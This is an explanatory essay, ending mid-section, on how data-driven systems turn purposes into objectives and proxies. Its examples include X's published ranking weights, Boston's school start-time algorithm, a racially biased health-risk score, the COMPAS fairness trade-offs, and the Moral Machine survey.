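# Conflicting and context-dependent objectives in data-driven systems, and the problem of delayed consequences

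## What is the objective of a data-driven system?

A data-driven system is software that bases its predictions, rankings, decisions or answers on patterns in data, whereas older software followed rules written by a programmer. Examples include the program that orders posts in a social media feed, the model a bank uses to score loan applicants, and a chatbot. Every such system has an objective, which is the quantity its builders set it to maximize or minimize. This objective is distinct from the system's purpose. For example, a newspaper that installs a ranking program may want informed readers, but it can only give the program a count of clicks to maximize.

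The choice of objective affects more people than those who make it. A stakeholder is any person or group that the system affects, whether or not they use it. The stakeholders of a social media feed include its readers, the people who write the posts, the advertisers, and even someone without an account who is the subject of a rumour. Some effects take longer to appear than others. A click follows a ranking decision within seconds, while a change in what a reader believes or how well she sleeps may take months. A delayed consequence is an effect that appears only after the period in which anyone evaluates the decision. The time horizon of an evaluation or an objective is the length of future time it covers.

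### From a purpose to a formula

People start with a purpose, then choose a proxy, a measurable quantity that they use in place of an outcome that is costly, slow or impossible to measure. They turn the proxy into a formula, which engineers call an "objective function". The system then optimises this function by searching for the predictions or decisions that give it the best value. *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a brief from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a human operator specifies the objective function, which governs how the model changes as it learns. The subjective choices come before the system starts optimising. The Bennett School (2020), a public policy school at Cambridge, observed that a decision process often has several goals that nobody has ever defined mathematically. Whoever writes the function has to define those goals, and is therefore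 making policy.

A small-business lender provides a simple example of these steps. Its purpose might be to make loans that do some good and get repaid. Good is hard to measure, so the lender instead uses its records of whether past borrowers repaid. A model trained on those records gives each new applicant a score, here an estimated probability *p* of repayment. Suppose that a repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default costs it 400. The expected profit on a loan is then 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*), which is positive when *p* is above 0.8. So the lender accepts applicants who score above 0.8 and rejects the rest. This rule treats each applicant's score as fixed, although getting or being refused a loan can change it.

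The lender's purpose had two parts, but its proxy left one out because the lender only had data on repayment. If the lender adds that part back by valuing the jobs that a loan saves at 50 for every loan, repaid or not, the sum becomes 100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) + 50, and the threshold falls to 0.7. With the same model, data and applicants, everyone who scores between 0.7 and 0.8 now gets a loan.

An option is Pareto-optimal when no available alternative improves one objective without worsening another. Suppose the lender wants to increase both its profit and the number of businesses it funds. A threshold of 0.9 is not Pareto-optimal, because lowering it to 0.8 increases both. Lowering it further to 0.7 funds more businesses but reduces profit, so 0.8 and 0.7 are both Pareto-optimal. The arithmetic rules out 0.9 but gives no reason to prefer either of the other two, so someone has to decide what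 a saved job is worth to choose between them.

A feed has more to juggle. Its usual raw material is engagement, the observed use that people make of a service: clicks, watch time, replies, return visits. For each post that it might show, a model estimates the probability that this particular reader will click, reply, or report the post to the platform as breaking its rules. The ranking program then makes a weighted sum, a single score that comes from multiplying each objective by a weight and adding the results:

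score = (click weight × probability of a click) + (reply weight × probability of a reply) + (report weight × probability of a report)

The report weight is negative, and posts with higher scores go nearer the top. In both the feed and the lender's system, a learned model makes predictions, and people set by hand how the system uses them.

### The weights that Twitter and X published

Twitter (now X) released much of its recommendation code in March 2023. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, no major social media platform had published its engagement formula before. People who read the files reported the individual weights. *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists two kinds of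 "good click" at 11 and 10, negative feedback at −74 and a report at −369. But NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, which relies on a readme file spotted by a former Facebook data scientist, says a reply is worth 27 retweets and a like is worth half a retweet. The first set of weights makes a reply worth 27 likes, so somebody may have mixed up likes and retweets, or Twitter may have edited the file between the two readings.

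Those numbers are out of date. X added a configuration with working weights to its public code on 13 August 2026, as Antipov (2026) reported for a Russian security news site in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). *X published the real rules of reach* (2026), a blog post, gives the August weights as 0.4 for a click, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report, and Social Media Today gives the same figure for reports. X has continued to adjust the weights. One user who follows every release, Mick, is the source for the last column below (in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*) and for the August value of "not interested".

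| Predicted action | Twitter, 2023 | X, August 2026 | X, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click | 11 or 10 ("good" clicks only) | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | 20 between mutual followers |
| Negative feedback / "not interested" | −74 | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Report | −369 | −234 | −234 |

Doubling every weight in a column would not change the order of posts, so only the proportions within a column matter. Comparing weights across a row therefore cannot show that X became more relaxed about reports. A report weighed about 27 times as much as a reply in 2023, and about 47 times as much in August 2026.

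Small differences in these numbers can change what people see. Suppose the model gives one post a 30% chance of a click, a 2% chance of a reply and a 0.01% chance of a report, and gives another post chances of 10%, 5% and 0.05%. With the August weights, the first post scores 0.197 and the second 0.173, so the first ranks higher. If X had set the report weight anywhere between 0 and −175, the second post would have ranked higher, despite its greater chance of being reported.

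*A Like Is Worth 0.5*, JOPR's walk through the code, explains that each weight multiplies the model's prediction of how likely one reader is to take an action, not a count of other readers who have taken it. One report therefore does not cancel 468 likes, a popular claim after the August release that came from dividing the report weight, 234, by the like weight, 0.5. Reports are also very rare, and a tiny probability needs a large multiplier to have much influence. According to a comment in the code, the weights account for how often people take each action.

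That makes the weights a poor guide to X's values, because each one mixes a judgement of importance with a correction for rarity. Social Media Today lists a mute at −59 and a block at −31, for example, even though a block seems the stronger objection. The weighted sum is also only part of the objective. JOPR counts about sixty predictions in the sum, compared with three in the example above, and five adjustments after it. For instance, X's engineers also chose to let an author's second post in the same batch keep only 62.5% of its score, and a post from a stranger keep 75%.

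### When the proxy becomes a target

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, holds that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people try to use it for control. The more familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

X had this problem with replies. Replies are a fair sign that a post is worth discussing until people learn that replies increase reach and start writing posts just to get them. In November 2026, by Mick's account, X added labels for posts that bait people into replying, sharing or clicking. X says its ranking does not count predicted replies for posts with the reply label, though Mick could not confirm that this exclusion was active. Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that X kept the systems that predict rule-breaking out of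 its August release so that bad actors could not work around them.

Changing the proxy does not remove the difficulty. In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced one model that better predicts how long a reader will spend on a post and another that looks for posts people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* allows that careful explanations might benefit, but notes that an outrageous claim can hold attention just as well. Musk also published a chart of the seconds people spend on X. Time spent was therefore both what the first model predicts and his evidence of success, which leaves no independent check on whether that time was worth spending.

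### A goal that people may not share

So far, the owners of the lender and the feed have known what they wanted but had trouble measuring it. The textbook *Data Science in Context* (2022), by Alfred Spector, Peter Norvig, Chris Wiggins and Jeannette Wing, describes a harder situation. In a conversation printed in Communications of the ACM, Spector said that many uses of data science require balancing near-term and long-term objectives and the needs of different stakeholders, and that society may not agree on what the system should achieve. He gave the example of "how much fun—or how addictive—should a video game be?"

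A games company can measure to the minute how long people play, but long sessions might mean that people enjoy the game or that some cannot stop. A designer who optimizes the game for minutes played gets more of both. Wiggins added that a company may not have foreseen that people would later call its product addictive for young children. He said the company could change the design to discourage long play, though some people there might not agree that there was a problem.

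The "Clear Objectives" entry in the book's checklist for new projects asks for well-specified objectives "that align with what we truly want to happen". Minutes played is perfectly well specified, but people can disagree about whether it aligns with what "we" want, since "we" includes the player, the parents and the shareholders. The chapter *Setting the Right Objectives* (Spector, Norvig and colleagues, 2022) accordingly lists the balance of benefits across affected parties as a challenge separate from clarity. Spector later conceded in a column for Communications of the ACM that identifying the trade-offs does not tell anyone how to balance them. He recommends integrity, some established principles of research ethics and a broader education, with more economics, history and political science. That is sensible advice for training engineers, but it will not give the games company a numerical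 objective that balances these interests.

Institutions have long coped with such disagreements by leaving the goal vague. The economist Diane Coyle and the machine learning researcher Adrian Weller argue that automation makes this harder. Their 2020 *Science* paper, *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy challenges*, suggests that having to make objectives explicit may expose trade-offs that policy had kept implicit. Coyle expands on this in *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy*, published by Brookings. Policies often emerge as compromises between people who want different things, and the compromise holds because nobody has to say which aim comes first. People who disagree about whether prison is for retribution or rehabilitation can still agree on sentencing guidelines, but an algorithm needs an explicit aim.

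One of her cases is emergency lending to businesses during the pandemic, where the money could go to the firms with the most employees or to those most likely to repay. Officials can draw up criteria for a scheme without deciding between these aims, but to automate the decision they must choose whether to save jobs, maximise repayments, or weight the two equally. The government faces the same kind of choice as the lender choosing between thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8.

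Coyle's other case is the algorithm that produced grades in the UK when the pandemic stopped school exams. It put most weight on matching each school's results from earlier years, which served the unannounced aim of preventing grade inflation. It also marked down the best pupils at schools with poor records, while small classes, which are common in private schools, avoided this because they provided too little data. After a few days of uproar, the government dropped the results and used the teachers' predictions. In Coyle's view, holding each school's grades steady was incompatible with treating each pupil fairly, and statisticians might have warned the government if it had stated its aim beforehand.

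Some scholars welcome making the trade-off explicit. They argue that an algorithm can then follow a more exact instruction, such as predicting reoffending under a rule that equal proportions of different groups get bail, and still do better than judges. Coyle grants that openness might be healthy in the end, but she doubts that it resolves political conflict, particularly where people do not trust the institution involved. She also notes that a precise objective is uncontroversial when interests align, as in fraud detection, where a bank and its customers both want less fraud. The grades affair suggests that vague objectives harm people too, since a pupil can lose a university place whether or not anyone wrote down the reason.

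### Values, effects and timing

People who argue about an objective often disagree about several things at once, and the video game example helps separate them. A parent and a teenage player may agree on every fact about the game and still want different things from it. More data will not settle that disagreement, because it is about values.

Or they both want the child to do well, but neither knows whether two hours a night at age eleven does any damage by fifteen. Evidence can reduce this ignorance of effects, but it helps less the further off the effect is. Norvig recalled a project that could usefully tell hospitals how many staff they would need for Covid patients three days ahead, but not thirty. The system may also change what it is trying to predict through a feedback loop, in which its decisions change the people or data that its later decisions depend on. For example, a game that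 adapts to its players also trains them.

Two people could agree on what is good and on what will happen, but still differ over how much a harm in five years should count against fun tonight. Putting this in a formula requires a discount factor, a number usually between 0 and 1 that multiplies the value of an outcome for each period of delay. With a factor of 0.9 a year, a harm of 100 that is five years away counts as 59, while with a factor of 1 it counts in full. Studying the players will not show which factor is right.

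A published weight does not show which of these problems the engineers who set it were dealing with. In late 2026, X increased the penalty for "not interested" from −43.2 to −55.72. Its engineers may have decided that annoyed readers deserve more consideration, found that annoyed readers leave, or begun to care more about next year's audience than this week's clicks. They may only have been correcting for how rarely people press the button.

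## Why do the objectives of different groups conflict?

Groups can conflict because they want different things, as a parent and a teenager do when they argue over a video game. They can also conflict when they want the same thing and there is not enough of it for everyone. Boston's school system faced this problem in 2017, when it used a computer program to redraw its timetable.

### Too few good start times

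Each of a city's school buses serves several schools in a morning, so those schools have to start at different times. WGBH's *Parents demand district ditch early classes for elementary students* (2017) cites surveys in which most Boston parents wanted a start between 8:00 and 8:30, but giving everyone that slot would take far more buses. The city held a contest to find a better system, and Dimitris Bertsimas of MIT won it with two doctoral students, Arthur Delarue and Sébastien Martin.

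Their program planned bus routes to use fewer buses and drive fewer miles while still providing wheelchair access and home pick-ups. It also proposed a start time for every school, which meant balancing several aims. The Regulatory Review's *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (2019) quotes MIT professor Joichi Ito's list: letting high school pupils sleep more, getting younger children home before dark, supporting children with special needs, lowering costs and increasing equity.

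These aims conflicted because the schools shared the same buses. To start high schools later, the district had to start many elementary schools earlier, some of them at 7:15. Under the old timetable, 31% of Black, 27% of Latino and 10% of white elementary pupils started before 8:00. Under the new one, just under half of each group would have done so. The plan therefore made elementary pupils more equal by giving every group more early starts. The plan looked better across all ages, because about 54% of each group would have started between 8:00 and 9:00. Before, 39% of white pupils started in that slot, and they were the only group for whom it was the most common.

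The program changed the start times of 105 of the city's 125 schools, moving some from 9:30 to 7:15 a.m. (WBUR, 2017). One mother told the school committee about small children waiting for a bus at 6:30 a.m. Another, a single mother of five, asked who would pay for after-school care. Some families with children at different schools would have had three bus schedules to manage. More than 8,000 people signed a petition against the plan.

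MIT team members noticed that most critics came from wealthier parts of the city. But two civil rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights, also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less freedom to change their schedules. Equal shares of each start time burden families unequally when only some parents can ask their employers for different hours.

The superintendent, Tommy Chang, withdrew the new start times on 22 December 2017. In a letter printed in full in the Dorchester Reporter's *BPS will not implement new bell times after community rebuke*, he maintained that the schedule would have met its academic goals but conceded that it disrupted families more than the district had intended. The city kept the new bus routes, which removed nearly 50 buses and saved an estimated $3 million to $5 million a year, but gave up as much as $15 million more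 by dropping the start times. The teachers' union pointed out that the withdrawal also hurt schools that start at 9:30 and finish after 4:10, and families who had welcomed a later start for their teenagers.

People still disagree about what went wrong. *Let's Have a Conversation* (2026), a paper on software that helps people explore such timetables, attributes the failure to stakeholders feeling excluded. The city had consulted about 10,000 people, but it had not shown them clearly how the changes would affect their own children's days. Ito thought people would have accepted the schedule as better overall if they had understood its aims, though he doubted that privileged families would volunteer to give up good start times so that poorer families could have them. The Regulatory Review acknowledges that perhaps no explanation would have been enough. That seems likely for at least some families,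 since parents whose school moved from 9:30 to 7:15 understood what they were losing.

### A proxy that suits whoever pays

Boston's aims were public, even if families disliked the result. In other cases, one party picks the proxy and the people affected never see that choice. American health systems run programmes that give extra care to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so many health systems and insurers buy software that scores patients by risk, then offer places to those with the highest scores.

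Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, obtained the data behind one of the most widely used of these products and compared the risk scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health histories. At any given score, Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores qualified them for extra help, and removing the disparity would have raised their share to 46.5%.

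The software predicted how much each patient would cost, as a proxy for how ill the patient was. Suppose two people have the same illnesses, but one sees specialists regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both costs exactly will rank the first person as more ill. Black patients were more often in the second person's position because they had worse access to care. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* notes that the software predicted costs equally well for both groups, so an engineer who checked its predictions against the bills would have found nothing wrong.

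Insurers naturally want to predict cost, because they pay it and have a record of every claim. Patients would presumably prefer a score based on illness, but they do not buy the software. This does not mean that anyone set out to disadvantage Black patients. Obermeyer and colleagues warn of convenient proxies that appear to work, and the manufacturer responded as if the bias were a mistake. It repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients, according to *Common healthcare algorithm biased reduces care for black patients* in Becker's Hospital Review. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined predicted cost with predicted health. The University of Chicago's Booth School of Business reports that this removed more than four-fifths of the bias on one measure.

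So a large part of this conflict came from a poor choice of proxy, which the parties could fix together. Some conflict remains because the number of places is fixed, so every sicker patient admitted under the new score displaces a healthier one. The insurer's interests may also differ from the patient's even after everyone understands the problem. If the programme's real purpose is to save money, a very sick person who rarely manages to see a doctor is a poor candidate, because there is little spending to reduce.

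### Errors that fall on different people

Some American courts use risk scores when they decide whom to release before trial, and all such scores are sometimes wrong. A score that is too high harms a defendant who would have stayed out of trouble, while one that is too low may harm the victim of a crime committed after release.

COMPAS, a product of the company Northpointe, rates defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and colleagues at the news organisation ProPublica examined the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. They counted a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, then checked who faced new charges within two years. Their main finding was that COMPAS wrongly flagged Black defendants almost twice as often as white ones. Northpointe replied that a flag meant much the same thing whoever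 received it, since similar proportions of flagged Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. ProPublica's own data support both claims:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (*p*): share of the group who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV): share of flagged people who reoffended | 63% | 59% |
| False negative rate (FNR): share of reoffenders whom COMPAS did not flag | 28% | 48% |
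| False positive rate (FPR): share of non-reoffenders whom COMPAS flagged | 45% | 23% |

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that these four quantities cannot vary independently. Take a group of *N* people, of whom *pN* reoffend. The tool flags a share 1 − FNR of the reoffenders, so it correctly flags (1 − FNR) × *pN* people. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of people whom the tool wrongly flags, and dividing that by (1 − *p*)*N*, the number who do not reoffend, gives the false positive rate:

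FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. Suppose a tool has a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in two groups of 1,000 people, with reoffending rates of 0.5 and 0.3. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. It also flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 0.30. In the second group, it flags 210 of the 300 reoffenders and 90 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of about 0.13. Someone who does not reoffend is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group as in the second.

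A court could require a false positive rate of 0.13 for both groups, but if flags are to remain 70% reliable, the tool would then miss 350 of the 500 reoffenders in the higher-rate group, up from 150. The court could instead lower the threshold for flagging people in the other group until its false positive rate also reached 0.30. The tool would then wrongly flag 210 people in that group, up from 90, without helping the higher-rate group.

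Different base rates of reoffending explain most of the gap in false positive rates between Black and white defendants in Broward County. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the Black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white rate. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because COMPAS correctly labeled a larger share of Black reoffenders as high risk.

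Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016). It concerns three conditions for scores that are probabilities. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 70% of the people who score 70% reoffend. The average score of reoffenders should be the same in both groups, and so should the average score of non-reoffenders. A score can meet all three conditions only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

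For the proof, let *p* be a group's base rate (the share of its members who reoffend), *y* the average score of those who reoffend, and *x* the average score of those who do not. Calibration makes the group's overall average score equal to its base rate, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, or *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). If two groups have the same *x* and *y* but different *p*, the equation can hold for both only when *y* is 1 and *x* is 0. This is perfect prediction, because every reoffender scores 100% and everyone else scores 0. When base rates are equal, imperfect scores can also meet the conditions, but they are not guaranteed to.

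### People who never use the system

Many of the people whom a recommender system affects never open the app. Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, map the groups with a stake in such systems, using a hypothetical music service as their example:

| Group | In music streaming | Some of their goals |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers, who receive recommendations | Listeners | Enjoyment, wellbeing |
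| Providers, who supply the items | Record labels | Revenue, new markets |
| Upstream, behind the providers | Artists and songwriters | Royalties, recognition |
| System, the platform itself | The streaming service | Revenue, loyal customers |
| Downstream, affected by what consumers choose | Concert venues | Ticket sales |

Third parties have an interest in the system even though they don't deal with it directly. On a job site, these include the agencies that enforce laws against discrimination in hiring. Downstream groups, who are affected by the choices consumers make, can matter most. For example, when a service recommends children's books to teachers, the children are downstream of the teachers, who are its consumers.

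A ranking that serves only its user never puts an item the user likes less above one the user likes more. Abdollahpouri, Adomavicius and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Personalization*, use this condition to separate ordinary recommenders from those that also serve other parties. Jannach (2022), in *Multi-Objective Recommender Systems*, gives the example of a hotel booking site, which may gain by recommending slightly more expensive rooms. If a guest has a 10% chance of booking a $100 room and an 8% chance of booking a $130 room, and the site takes 15% of the price, its expected commission is $1.50 from showing the cheaper room and $1.56 from showing the more expensive one. The site therefore makes more money by putting the guest's second choice first. Few companies discuss this openly, but Burke and colleagues found a note at the bottom of a Spotify help page where the company says that the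 cost of content, or whether it can make money from it, may influence its recommendations.

Conflicts also arise within a group, and their severity depends on what the system distributes. Abdollahpouri and colleagues observe that recommending a hit song to one listener takes nothing away from another, whereas recommending a good job to one applicant creates competition for the rest. Listeners therefore have little reason to compete with each other. Artists have more reason to, because a playlist has limited places and a famous singer may take one that would have introduced a new act.

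The evidence on how far these interests diverge is mixed. In *MS-Bridge*, Unger, Li and colleagues note that popular songs tend to satisfy listeners but leave new artists without an audience. Their recommender predicts outcomes for both groups and chooses songs with a formula that balances the two. On four datasets from Spotify, Last.fm and Alibaba, they report better results for both groups than existing methods. In a simulation, most listeners and artists were better off, and the benefits grew over time. They argue that each group gains from the other's presence, since listeners want more music and artists want more listeners.

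If that holds up, much of the apparent conflict between listeners and artists comes from recommenders that ignored artists. But these tests used past data and simulated users, and people may react differently to a playlist that a company gives them. Even if a majority are better off, a minority may not be. Jannach cites a similar result from retail, where two simple methods of favouring profitable items increased profit without much loss of accuracy. But he also reports that a music streaming site's recommender reduced the variety of what people listened to.

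There is much less research on everyone else. Burke and colleagues point out that the usual datasets contain little or nothing about people other than consumers, so a researcher who wants to know how a recommender affects songwriters has to find new data first. Non-users also have few ways to influence a platform. For example, someone without an account cannot use the report button on a rumour about her. Stray, Halevy and colleagues warn in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2023) that society may suffer if a platform considers only the wellbeing of individual users.

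### How much of the conflict is unavoidable?

The fairness theorems prove that some sets of criteria are incompatible, but the size of the conflict depends on how good the predictions are. If 90% of the flags in the earlier example were correct instead of 70%, with everything else the same, the false positive rates would be about 8% and 3%. The gap between the groups would shrink from 17 percentage points to about 4.

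The harm done by a mistaken score also depends on how the court uses it. If a court jails the people it flags, someone flagged by mistake can lose a job or a home. If the court instead reminded them of their court date or offered them drug treatment, a mistake would do much less harm, and there would be less reason to fight over how mistakes are distributed. Neither theorem covers this choice, because both deal with predictions and not with how courts act on them.

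Some of the criteria are also less worth having than others. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden imagines people in two rooms who each hold a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. A program reads the labels and predicts heads whenever the chance is above one half. Nobody could predict better, and the program treats both rooms identically. If one room has ten coins with a 90% chance of heads and ten with a 10% chance, while the other has ten at 60% and ten at 40%, the program will wrongly predict heads for about 10% of the coins that land tails in the first room and 40% in the second. If the program is fair, then fairness does not require equal false positive rates. Hedden concludes that calibration within groups is the only one of the usual statistical criteria that fairness might require.

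His argument is persuasive for coins with accurate labels, but defendants do not have such labels. A risk tool learns from records of arrests and charges, which are a proxy for crime. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an article by Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus, who point out that a person's record of offences can reflect racial bias in policing. If the police arrest one group more readily for the same behaviour, that group's measured base rate will be too high. A score could then be perfectly calibrated to the records and still overstate how dangerous the group is. In that case the sensible first step is to look for a better measure of crime, much as the makers of the health software did for illness.

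Some conflicts result mostly from waste. Like the lender's threshold of 0.9, Boston's old bus routes were worse than an available alternative, which did the same job with fewer buses. A few pupils may have had a longer walk to a new stop, but the savings did not require a worse start time for any school.

San Francisco's school timetable had this kind of waste. Before the pandemic, pupils could start at as many as 18 different times, according to UVA Darden, the business school where Delarue now teaches. He, Martin and Zhen Lian helped the district move its 133 schools to three start times in 2021, saving nearly $5.5 million a year. Their software produced a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with 30 minutes in Boston, so officials could add a constraint and see what trade-offs it required. The researchers looked for good enough schedules rather than a single best one.

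INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025) reports that a majority of surveyed elementary school families and staff approved. This does not prove that better tools would have saved Boston's plan, because a new state law required San Francisco to start its high schools later, and the district could change the timetable while pupils were still learning from home.

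Approval also varied by group. *Surprise?* (2023), a student research poster on the survey, reports an average satisfaction of 3.26 out of 5, where 3 is neutral. Asian families averaged 3.41 and African American families 2.98. The poster does not establish why, and the difference could reflect the start times their schools got or how easily each family could adapt. With only three start times for 133 schools, some families still had to accept a 7:50 start.

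## Why does the right objective differ between places and times?

An objective that suits one place can be wrong for another. San Francisco managed to change its school start times where Boston had failed to, perhaps because its laws and circumstances were different. People may hold different values, or they may share a value but live in different circumstances, as when a city with good buses and a village without them both want children to reach school on time. Laws differ between countries, and values, circumstances and laws all change over time. Anyone who moves a system to a new place needs to know which of these differences matters there, because local data helps mainly with unfamiliar circumstances.

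### What people in different countries value

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the best-known attempt to compare such values, analysed 39.6 million decisions about self-driving cars that people from 233 countries and territories made on a website. Each visitor saw a car whose brakes had failed and chose whether it should stay on course or swerve. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill three elderly people crossing against the signal, while swerving would kill the passengers (a man, a woman and a boy).

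The software drew nearly all of the 13 dilemmas in a session from about 26 million possibilities. The dilemmas varied nine factors, including the characters' age, sex, fitness and social status, how many there were, and whether they were crossing legally. Because the software mixed the factors at random, the researchers could isolate each one by comparing how often people spared characters with and without a given feature. People spared the young 49 percentage points more often than the elderly, or about three times in four when choosing between them. This was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over animals and more lives over fewer.

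The researchers then grouped 130 countries by the similarity of their answers and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places with French ties. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing those who were female or fit, and a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets. All three clusters had about the same moderate preference for sparing people who crossed legally.

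These differences are mostly in strength, not direction. In the countries the researchers plotted, the young had an advantage of roughly 40 to 60 percentage points, so people typically chose them between 70% and 80% of the time. Nearly every country also favoured women. A manufacturer that used one rule everywhere would therefore go against majority opinion less often than one might expect from the three clusters.

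There are good reasons not to program these answers into cars. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents chose to take part and were probably more interested in technology than the general population. Respondents also knew for certain who was a child and who would die, whereas a real car would have to estimate both. They also could not choose to treat everyone alike. When Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray offered people that option in a 2020 reply in *Nature*, most chose it, which suggests that part of the measured preference came from the format of the website's questions.

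A more basic problem is that even a perfect survey can record preferences people learned from unjust surroundings. Respondents in countries with more economic inequality were more inclined to save an executive over a homeless person. The preference for sparing women was weaker in countries where women have worse prospects of health and survival. A designer who matched each country's answers would therefore give less protection to people who are already disadvantaged. Germany's ethics commission took the opposite approach in 2017 and ruled out any distinction by personal features, including age. Awad and colleagues accept that governments may overrule public opinion in this way, but they warn of a backlash the first time a car sacrifices a child.

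The same question arises for chatbots in far more ordinary decisions, such as how blunt to be or whether to put family duty before personal ambition. *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* (Lily Hong Zhang, Smitha Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading language models. Training models on people's choices between those answers may not help much, because people cannot choose an answer that no model offers.

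It is harder to say which country's values a given model reflects. Researchers often give models questions from international surveys and look for the country with the closest answers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, 2025) found that small differences in how the questions were presented changed the results. A model's closeness to a culture on some issues also did not predict its closeness on others, and telling a model to answer as a member of a particular culture had erratic effects. These findings cast doubt on claims that a model has the values of a particular country, but not on the differences between people, which the survey of 15,000 measured directly.

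### The same value in different circumstances

In *The Limits of Data*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes how medieval English landholders measured land in hides. A hide was the amount needed to support an average family, so it covered more ground where the soil was poor. Judging a hide took local knowledge of the soil, fish and deer, and of what happened in a drought. When distant officials took over, they switched to acres, which anyone can measure but don't show whether the land can support a family.

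Nguyen argues that all large datasets involve this exchange. For strangers to be able to use and combine data, the people who collect it have to leave out whatever only makes sense locally. He writes each of his students a page of comments that reflects what the student was trying to do, then gives a letter grade, but law schools see only the grade. Categories also remove local detail. The international classification of causes of death has separate entries for falls from a chair, a bed, a wheelchair and a commode, but it puts falls from trees, haystacks and embankments under "other". A health service that used those records to decide which falls to prevent would do better in a city than in a farming district.

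So the trouble often starts before anyone moves the system. Suppose the small-business lender trained its model in a city, where a missed monthly payment strongly predicted default. It then opens a branch in a region where farmers miss payments in spring and catch up after the harvest. The model gives a farmer a 70% chance of repaying when the true figure is 90%. The lender requires at least 80%, so it refuses a loan that had an expected profit of 50. The lender and the farmer want the same thing, and a few years of local records would correct the score.

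The objective may also need to change. If the lender values the jobs saved by each loan at 50, that might be reasonable in a city where people can find other work, but it could be far too low in a town with one employer. Retraining the model on local repayments would not reveal this, because that figure did not come from the data.

Andrew Selbst and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, call this kind of mistake the portability trap. Programmers learn to write reusable code, so they tend to treat a model that works in one setting as a finished tool for another. Selbst and colleagues argue that this habit is dangerous where fairness is involved, because what is fair in hiring may not be fair in a criminal court. Reused code keeps the criteria that a team agreed on for the original setting, but it doesn't include the team's reasons for choosing them.

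Privacy also depends on the setting. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity holds that people have a right to expect information to flow according to the norms of the setting in which they shared it. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it moves. A patient who tells her doctor about her depression expects the doctor to discuss it with a specialist in confidence. If the same fact reaches the lender's model, it is still accurate and might even improve the predictions, but the patient has good reason to object because the recipient and the terms have changed.

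Nissenbaum considers existing norms open to criticism. She would accept a new flow of information that served the purposes of the setting better than the old one, as sharing hospital records might during an epidemic. Applying her theory therefore means asking the same questions everywhere and expecting the answers to differ.

### One credit model under different laws

Suppose the lender's model approves 60% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants without using race. A second model, built on different data, would earn the same profit while approving 58% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Whether the lender may keep the first model depends on where and when it operates and what the loan is for.

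In American law, disparate impact is the disproportionate effect of a neutral policy on a protected group. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending, and NCLC, a consumer law centre, notes that it covers business loans as well as consumer credit. From 1977 to 2026, the Act's implementing regulation included an "effects test", which could make a practice illegal even if the lender did not intend to discriminate. A lender could defend the practice by showing a legitimate business need, unless a less discriminatory practice would meet that need just as well. The second model earns as much as the first, so the lender would have struggled to defend the first.

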